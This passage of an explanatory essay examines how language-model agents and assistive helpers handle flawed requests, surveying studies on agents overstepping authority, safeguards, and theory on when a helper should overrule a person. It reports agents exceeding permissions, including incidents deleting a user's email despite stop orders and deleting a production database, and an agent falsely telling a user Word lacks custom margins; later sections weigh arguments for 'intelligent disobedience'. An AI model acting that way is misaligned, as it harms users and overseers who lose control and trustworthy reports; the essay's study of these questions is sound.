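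In the sip-and-puff study, a user whose deliberate command was blocked could look for another command. The driver on the crossing may have time for only one more attempt, and she can't be expected to remember a menu setting or a different key. If the car won't move, her best option may be to get out, losing the car but possibly saving her life.

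## Language-model agents and flawed requests

A language-model agent is a language model that can take actions on a computer. It reads the user's request and chooses an action, such as opening a file or clicking a button. The software around the model, called a harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next one. A car has to interpret an accelerator press within about a second, but an agent usually has time to ask the user what she meant, and it can often check her request against the files or web pages it is working on.

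Requests can be flawed in several ways, as these invented examples show:

| Flaw | Request | What the agent could check |
|---|---|---|
| Typing mistake | "Delete reprot.txt" | Whether the folder contains only "report.txt" |
| False premise | "Cancel my Tuesday flight", when the flight is on Thursday | The booking |
| Missing detail | "Buy me toothpaste" | Past orders |
| Contradiction | "Cut this to one page but keep every table", when the tables fill two pages | The length of the tables |
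| Method that doesn't serve the aim | "Empty the downloads folder so the update will fit", when the folder is nearly empty | How much space that would free |

Checking reveals only mistakes that conflict with the facts. If the folder contains both "report1.txt" and "report2.txt" and the user types the wrong digit, the agent will find no error. DWIM likewise missed wrong names that were already defined. In the contradictory request, the agent can find the problem by itself, but only the user knows whether the length or the tables matter more.

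### What replaces the error model

Unlike a phone keyboard, a language-model agent has no explicit error model. Nobody specifies how often people type "Tuesday" when they mean "Thursday", and the agent does not normally calculate a probability for each possible meaning that a designer could compare with Horvitz's threshold.

A language model learns from large amounts of text, including people's mistakes and other people's replies to them. Its developer then trains it further to behave as intended. The model probably learns a good deal about how people err, but this knowledge is mixed with everything else it has learned, so engineers can't adjust it separately, unlike a weight in Google's older keyboard decoder.

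Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish guidelines describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic uses its guidelines, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in training its Claude models. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all of a user's files after being asked to "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

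OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. It also ranks instructions by source, which helps when a user's request conflicts with an application developer's rule.

These guidelines resemble Horvitz's choice between acting, asking and waiting, but they contain no numbers. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the model to judge when a question is worth interrupting the user, so of two models trained on the same sentence, one could ask far more questions than the other. The harness can add instructions, or require the user's approval for certain actions regardless of what the model decides.

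### Missing details

Users often leave out details because they have not thought of them yet. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a web-browsing agent in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Each person did 10 standard tasks and 10 of their own choice, and could take over from the agent at any time. The agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6 on the standard tasks, compared with 6.1 and 0.9 on the tasks people chose themselves.

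People intervened to correct the agent's mistakes, deal with web pages it couldn't operate, and add preferences they had left out. Someone buying toothpaste might mention a brand only after seeing the agent choose a different one. Asking about brands at the start might not have helped, because the person could have answered that any brand would do. But agents also ignored requirements that people had stated, such as a price limit, so an intervention doesn't show that the request was incomplete.

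Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would step in, so the agent could pause and ask at that point. In a later user study, this raised ratings of the agent's usefulness by 36.8%.

This is a promising way to time questions, but if a user didn't notice a wrong choice, the training data shows no intervention, and the model learns that the agent could safely continue. The researchers also left out the group of users who rarely intervened, and these users may be the most likely to miss a mistake.

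### Accepting false reports

Suppose a customer tells a phone company's agent that she has switched on mobile data, but she is looking at the wrong setting. If the agent accepts her report, it will look for the fault elsewhere, but if it asks her to read out the name of the setting, it may find the problem immediately.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, found that this kind of misplaced trust was one of agents' recurring failures. They had one language model play the user and another rewrite the user's manner over several rounds, and they kept the versions that made the agent fail more often. Other checks rejected simulated users who made the task impossible.

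The new users lowered GPT-5.4's average score on telecom support tasks from 81.5% to 56.2%. The researchers repeated the search for seven agents on four kinds of task, and scores fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 percentage points.

Researchers compared 139 pairs of GPT-5.4 conversations to find out why the agent in each pair succeeded with the ordinary simulated user but failed at the same task with a new one. Agents often trusted unverified reports when users gave little information or left a wrong assumption uncorrected. When users revealed their requests bit by bit, agents tended to overlook some of the options or wrongly assume that they lacked a tool.

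Human reviewers found an identifiable mistake by the agent in 143 of the 150 failures they examined. But the comparison doesn't show how often agents accept false reports, or that a particular habit caused a particular failure. The simulated users also affected the results, as the 25-point drop shrank to less than five points when a different language model played the same telecom users.

An agent that doubted every report would also be tiresome. Checking is most worthwhile when the agent can inspect the setting directly or when acting on a false report would do lasting harm.

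### Changing a request that was correct

Agents can also fail to carry out requests that have nothing wrong with them. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent running on GPT-5 on their own computers for three weeks. The agent completed 52.5% of the 1,258 commands they gave it in 12 programs, including Word and Excel.

Most of the failures came from poor execution, so they provide little evidence about how the agent handles users' mistakes. Some still had the effect of a false correction. In 68 of the 597 unsuccessful attempts (11.4%), the agent fell back on a common option despite the user's instructions. When asked for custom margins, for example, it sometimes chose Word's "Normal" or "Narrow" setting. In another case, an agent failed to find the custom margins and reported that Word had no such option, as if the user were mistaken.

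The agent may have chosen "Normal" because it couldn't find the right dialog box, not because it inferred that the user wanted ordinary margins. The result is like Excel changing a gene name to a date, since a common choice replaces the user's. A blind user may also find it harder to notice the wrong margins.

Participants wanted the agent to ask for missing information and explain its plans, especially before actions that were hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Others wanted help finding a control so they could do the task themselves.

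### When an agent does more than the user asked

Few people list everything an agent must not do, so requests often leave out their limits. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within those limits. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They then ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

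Each task had a list of actions that the user's request did not authorise. The agent exceeded its authority in a run if it took any of those actions, whether or not it did any harm. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and allowed it to consult a forum. The agent found the right fix but also used the user's account to post a reply that included sensitive code. This exceeded its authority because the user had only given it permission to read the forum.

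Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Greater reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one.

The 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use, because the tasks came from situations in which agents had already overstepped and were probably more likely than ordinary work to lead to overstepping. However, the test counted only the listed actions and would have missed others. A language model judged the runs, but a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its judgements about authority.

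Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action would directly harm safety or privacy. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. These agents showed little sign of the extra caution that Horvitz's threshold requires when a mistake could do more harm.

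### Whether stating the limits helps

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write code and manage files. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two project files, two junk files and an old file with the only copy of some passwords and keys. The agent should delete only the junk. Three of the four products tested also deleted the old file.

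The researchers ran 76 scenarios with and without a passage stating what the user had authorised, keeping everything else the same. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with limits stated | Overstepped without them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

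Stating the limits clearly helped here, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In a larger set of scenarios that also varied in other ways, the difference for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The researchers chose the first set by hand and describe its larger effect as an upper bound.

The full test covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. An automatic program looked for forbidden actions and probably overcounted them, since in a sample that people checked, it caught every real case but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms. *SNARE* (2026) separately tested coding agents in generated scenarios designed to provoke such behaviour, and the agents took unauthorised actions in 19.51% of runs. This is close to the 19.2% in Zhang and colleagues' study only by coincidence, since the tasks and scoring were different.

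### What clarifying questions gain and cost

Zhang and colleagues' agents could ask a simulated user for guidance. They asked before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents exceeded the user's authority in 14.0% of runs with a question and 21.6% of runs without one.

If the questions caused the whole difference, adding them to 100 runs would prevent about eight oversteps, or one for every 13 runs. With one question per run, asking would be worthwhile if an overstep did more than 13 times as much harm as an interruption. This threshold would easily justify asking before deleting a database, but perhaps not before archiving an advertisement.

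Runs in which the agent asked questions did better even after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but the questions may not have caused the difference. A task with an obvious limit could make an agent both more likely to ask and more likely to stay within that limit. A better test would give agents identical tasks and randomly allow or prevent questions. Runs with questions still failed 14% of the time, so asking about one action doesn't ensure that an agent will handle the next one properly.

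Qu and colleagues found a much larger difference between harnesses. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which the researchers describe as an "ask-to-continue" system. Across models, OpenHands completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% against 69.9%. This suggests that agents can ask before continuing and still finish their work, although OpenHands' overstepping rate excludes runs that ran out of time.

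Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands but found little difference between harnesses, whose average rates ranged from 18.1% to 19.7%. OpenHands' advantage may therefore depend on its settings or the kind of task.

In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users of agents that operate web pages. Some agents disrupted people's work by asking for confirmation too often, while others bought the wrong items or sent messages to the wrong place. Users responded by supervising their agents closely, restricting what they gave them, or running them on an isolated system, all of which took effort.

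The benchmark results are weak evidence about that effort, because a simulated user answers immediately and never gets annoyed. A real user may have left the room, as Teitelman's users did when they went for coffee.

### An inbox and a database

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts an incident from the posts of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 23 February 2026, she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same process had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but this time the agent began deleting messages. It continued when she told it to stop, so she ran to her computer to stop it there.

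SmarterArticles suggests that the system lost her rule when it condensed the much larger inbox to fit the model's working memory. If so, the agent used its own judgement only because it no longer had her instruction. When she questioned it afterwards, it replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, because a language model can give a plausible account of its actions without a reliable record of what caused them.

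The second incident, in April 2026, involved the programming tool Cursor running one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. According to a post by its user, Jer Crane, which Qu and colleagues cite, the agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds. No confirmation prompt stopped it, and the deletion also removed a backup stored on the same volume.

Both stories come from the people who used the agents. They show how much damage a single wrong action can do, but not how often such actions occur. The inbox case also shows the limits of stating a rule in the request, because Yue's instruction was explicit but nothing outside the model enforced it.

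### Confirmation, previews, undo and permissions

A harness can enforce limits even if the model forgets or misreads them. The table shows how four safeguards might have worked in the two incidents if the software had enforced them.

| Safeguard | Inbox | Database | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before deleting | Stops the deletion until Yue approves it | Stops the deletion until Crane approves it | People may approve without reading |
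| Preview of the changes | Lists the messages the agent would delete | Shows that the command affects the production database | Long lists are hard to check |
| Undo | Works if deleted messages go to a recoverable folder | Needs a backup stored elsewhere | Fails if nobody notices in time |
| Limits on permissions | Read-only access prevents deletion | No right to delete production data | Also blocks deletions the user wants |

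Confirmation requests work best when they are rare. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and the user would object to two of them. If it asks about every action, 98 of the questions are unnecessary, and the user may start approving actions automatically. If it asks only about the 10 actions that are hardest to undo, and these include the two bad ones, the user is more likely to notice them.

The agent also has to ask for approval at the right moment. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) tests this in a set of 225 tasks for agents that assist blind and visually impaired people. In 43 of the tasks, the agent succeeds only if it stops for approval before the final action. For example, it may fill in the details of a payment but must not press the button that sends it. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 44% of tasks overall, but that figure also reflects navigation failures, so it doesn't show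 how often the model failed to stop.

A preview gives the user more information than a simple request to continue. A user can judge "Delete 3,000 messages?" more easily when she can see that the list includes messages from her bank. For a blind user, the preview has to put the important changes first, since a screen reader presents a long list one item at a time.

Undo lets the agent work without interruption, so it suits moving files or changing a document's format, but it can't recall an email that someone has already read.

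Limits on permissions are the only one of the four that doesn't depend on the user noticing anything during the task, but they are rather crude. An agent allowed to delete advertisements may also be able to delete a bank letter, and the harness can't always distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left such actions technically possible in their test, so the 19.2% describes agents without this protection.

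The safeguards also affect unusual but deliberate requests differently. If a user wants to delete an old database and its backup, a confirmation delays her by one click, while a permission limit makes her change a setting or delete the data herself. That is reasonable if she does it once a year, but if she has to do it every day, she may give the agent permanent full access.

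## When a helper should overrule a person

Even an agent with strict limits on its permissions must sometimes choose between its own judgement and the user's. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this choice to a simple game. It analyses when an AI system would let a person switch it off, but the reasoning applies to any helper that can either act or leave the decision to someone else.

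In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for the person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth zero, and the robot aims only to do what is best for the person.

### Deferring to someone who may be wrong

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is then worth 2 on average. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6.

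If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e

When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot inclined to act should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the action has a 40% chance of being bad, the robot should act without asking once the person's error rate exceeds 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

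Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if the action might be either good or bad. For people who make mistakes, they assumed noisy rationality, so a person errs less often when more is at stake. If the action is worth U, she allows it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

With β at 5, the person decides wrongly 12% of the time when 10 units are at stake, but 45% of the time when only 1 is. In the example, where 10 units are at stake, waiting for her decision is worth 4.8 and acting without it is worth 2, so the robot should consult her. If only 1 unit were at stake, waiting would be worth 0.15 and acting 0.2, so the robot should make that trivial decision itself.

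When the robot's estimate of U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of its other two options is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore more attractive when the robot is less certain and when her decisions depend more on how good the action is. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

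Noisy rationality assumes people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which doesn't describe every mistake. A driver who presses the wrong pedal in front of a shop window has a lot at stake, but his foot can still slip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving.

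The game also assumes that asking does no harm. If the interruption does 1 unit of harm, waiting is worth 5 − 10e, and the robot should act without asking once e exceeds 0.3. Designers can't avoid the problem by making a robot unsure about everything. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, extra uncertainty made the robot defer more readily, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

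### Learning when to disobey

Milli and colleagues studied a helper that can compare each new order with earlier ones. Suppose a woman tells her car every morning to take either the quiet road or the fast one. She always prefers the same road but gives the wrong order 20% of the time. If both preferences were equally likely at first, seven orders for the quiet road and two for the fast one make the odds 1,024 to 1 that she prefers the quiet road. If she then orders the fast road, the odds are still 256 to 1. A car that takes the quiet road anyway will almost certainly be right, while one that always obeys is right on only 80% of mornings.

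Milli and colleagues proved more generally that a helper with a correct model of the person can do at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and can do better unless the person is perfectly rational. The helper eventually gains more by disobeying people who make more mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn what they want.

The result changes if the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the woman wants the fast road when she is late, which happens one morning in four, but the car's model doesn't include lateness. The car treats her orders for the fast road as mistakes and always takes the quiet one. It is now right on 75% of mornings, while obeying her would still be right on 80%. The car is also wrong every time she is late, when a wrong choice may do the most harm.

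In Milli and colleagues' simulations, helpers with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than blind obedience. Helpers with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience. This is a good reason to give a helper too many possible explanations for an order rather than too few.

A helper can also have a model in which some orders never make sense. Milli and colleagues describe three actions with two features each, scored (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The helper assumes the person gives the features weights θ₁ and θ₂, which can be positive or negative. The actions are then worth −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. If the sum of the weights is positive, the last action is best, and if it is negative, the first is best. The middle action can tie with the others but is never the only best choice, so the helper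 won't carry it out however often the person orders it.

The actions might be turning a fan down, leaving it alone and turning it up, with airflow and noise as the features. Someone who likes the current speed would keep telling the helper to leave the fan alone, and the helper would keep changing it, because its model allows for people who want more or less of something but not for anyone who wants a particular amount.

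Milli and colleagues propose detecting such gaps with a trial period in which the helper obeys every order while testing its model. For each order, the helper finds the preference that would make that order most likely, then checks whether the order is the best action under that preference. If too many orders fail the check, the model probably has the wrong features and the helper should keep obeying. Otherwise, it can start using its own judgement. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this method did better than using inferred preferences from the start when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

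The check would probably work for the fan, because every order to leave the fan alone would fail it. But it would miss the problem with the car. There are only two roads, and each order is the best one under some preference, so every order the woman gives passes and the car starts overruling her when the trial ends. Zurek and colleagues' robot arm has a similar limitation, because it returns control only when no known goal explains the person's movement.

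### Why behaviour cannot separate errors from preferences

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that no amount of behaviour is enough by itself to infer a person's preferences. They describe a person as a set of preferences and a "planner" that turns those preferences into actions, including through biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and any preferences can produce any behaviour given a suitable planner.

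The woman in the car may like quiet roads and sometimes give the wrong order. But three absurd explanations fit her orders just as well:

- She wants to give exactly the orders she gives, and never makes a mistake.
- She has no preferences and gives these orders anyway.
- She wants to avoid giving these orders, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not a reliable way to find out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the preferences and the planner. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd ones need very little more, so they are among the simplest. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as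 possible, because the second adds only two minus signs to the first.

The researchers prove these points for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it would have to include why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

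Inference can still work in practice, but the helper's designers must supply an assumption about how people err. Keyboard designers, for example, assume that fingers usually land near the intended key, which rules out a typist who always wants the opposite of what she types.

### Where the missing assumption can come from

Armstrong and Mindermann propose explicitly stating normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what behaviour counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these beliefs, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake.

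Researchers disagree about how accurate such assumptions need to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of a simulated person did not cause large errors in the inferred preferences. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) says this kind of inference can be highly brittle when the model is wrong.

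A person's bias can help the helper infer what she wants, provided the helper knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person choosing whether to pass a dangerous hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so the helper can't learn her preference from her choice. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she wants more, which reveals her preference.

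Evidence beyond the person's choices can also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in poker instead of folding. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. Knowing how she reached her decision would distinguish the two explanations, because she considers the cards in the first and Bob's manner in the second. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help too, although interpreting that behaviour requires further assumptions.

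Sometimes an observer can take the goal as given. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if we can assume a player wants to win, her choices become better evidence of what she believes.

A helper can also change the situation and observe how the user responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees which option a user chooses but not how it turns out. Suppose a tool works 40% of the time, and the user mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes. If the user learns from the outcomes as she perceives them, she will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose tool works 55% of the time.

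If the observer makes the tool fail repeatedly, an unbiased user will give up on it, but a user with strong confirmation bias will discount the failures and carry on because she is already sure that the tool works. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can identify confirmation bias, but it may not reveal a fixed bias like the one in the example. The test also requires the helper to make things go wrong for the user on purpose, which would often be unacceptable.

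Another option is to learn people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people moving around small grid maps. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks and some gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers inferred what these people wanted, planned the best route to it, and measured how much of the possible reward the route earned.

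| Model of how the simulated people plan | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned first from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the goals, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned together with the goals, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the program had to learn both the goals and the planner with almost nothing to tell them apart. Assuming that people are roughly competent solved most of the problem.

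The results for learned biases are less impressive than they look, because every method in the table used a neural network that planned imperfectly. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the reward, while the method trained on known goals earned about 87%. The simulated people also had the same bias in every task, but a real person may be impatient about food and careful about money.

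Real people also improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what someone wants while she is still learning to get it. They prove that some methods are guaranteed to work under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

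These replies all assume that the person has a definite preference beneath her mistakes. Many behavioural economists make the same assumption when they recommend helping people choose as they would with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that this idea treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. Their best argument concerns a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. Giving him perfect attention, memory and self-control might not settle which he prefers, because he could reason flawlessly and still feel more like eating whichever he sees first.

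If they are right, a feeding robot that calculates a 90% chance that the customer really wants fruit may be estimating something that doesn't exist. Neither more data nor a better model of his biases would help. The robot might also create the preference it reports by choosing which bowl to put in front of him.

The argument is much weaker for slips, such as typing "thew" for "the". The person can confirm the mistake immediately, and will give the same answer however the question is worded. A designer could therefore test whether people consistently say they didn't mean an action when they see it. If they do, the helper has probably found a mistake. If their answer depends on how the helper asks, the helper should leave the choice alone.

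### The case for a right to err

Even when a person is about to act against her own clear preference, a helper may not have the right to stop her. Overruling someone for her own good is called paternalism, and John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against it in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, even if someone else could arrange it better, and that people develop their judgement only by making choices.

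The law gives this view some support. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 bars anyone from treating a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General Comment No. 1* (2014), recognises a right to take risks and make mistakes. This matters for assistive robots because other people have often made decisions for disabled people.

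Mathematical models of helping don't naturally include a right to self-determination. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot designed only to serve an irrational person's preferences would gain by taking control away from her. They define overriding someone as putting her in a situation where her actions serve her preferences badly. By that definition, a robot also overrides her if it could make her perfectly rational and doesn't. They acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination.

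Horvitz's threshold has a similar gap, because a helper that follows it will act whenever it is certain of being right. To protect a person's right to err, a designer would have to count overruling the person as a loss even when the helper is right. A large enough gain could still outweigh that loss, but someone who believes in a right to err would say that some decisions belong to the person whatever the gain.

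A person's right to make mistakes doesn't extend to endangering others, for example by driving through a shop window with people behind it. Correcting a slip doesn't overrule a decision, because the person never decided to make the slip. People can also agree to be overruled, as drivers do when they choose Toyota's special key.

### The case for intelligent disobedience

A guide dog refuses to lead its handler into the road when a car is coming, even if she orders it forward. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that artificial helpers should have a similar ability. The best argument for this is that the dog is serving the handler's own goal. She wants to cross safely, and she relies on the dog because it can see the car and she can't.

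Mirsky describes five steps for a helper that may need to disobey. The helper keeps track of standing goals, such as its handler's safety, and interprets her immediate command. It then infers the plan behind the command and checks whether that plan conflicts with the goals. If it does, the helper can suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command. For example, a guide robot might find that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing that the handler can't use safely. It can suggest another route before they reach the crossing, instead of refusing an order there.

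*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically why a helper's extra information matters. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant has code written for one of the two. Only she knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

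| Her system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Their average payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, their average payoff is 7/4. So the assistant should sometimes act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

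But if the assistant could tell her which code it has, she could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a helper able to share everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational person. The argument for disobedience is therefore strongest when the helper has no time or means to explain. Unlike a guide dog, a guide robot could often say "car coming" and let the handler decide.

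Partial explanations have less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues found that limited communication, or more information for the person, can mean the helper should defer less often. Their results assume that the person and the helper share a goal and follow the best joint plan, which may not be true of real users and programs.

A helper with better information about one thing isn't necessarily a better judge of everything else. Mirsky cites grammar checkers that correct text without asking, on the grounds that they often apply the rules better than their users do. But a program that applies every grammar rule perfectly can still change a rare surname that the writer spelled correctly.

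Mirsky's scale of disobedience extends well beyond the guide dog's refusal to include a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. If the car infers a crisis wrongly, it puts other people at risk, whereas a dog that mistakenly refuses to cross leaves its handler on the pavement, where she can try again.
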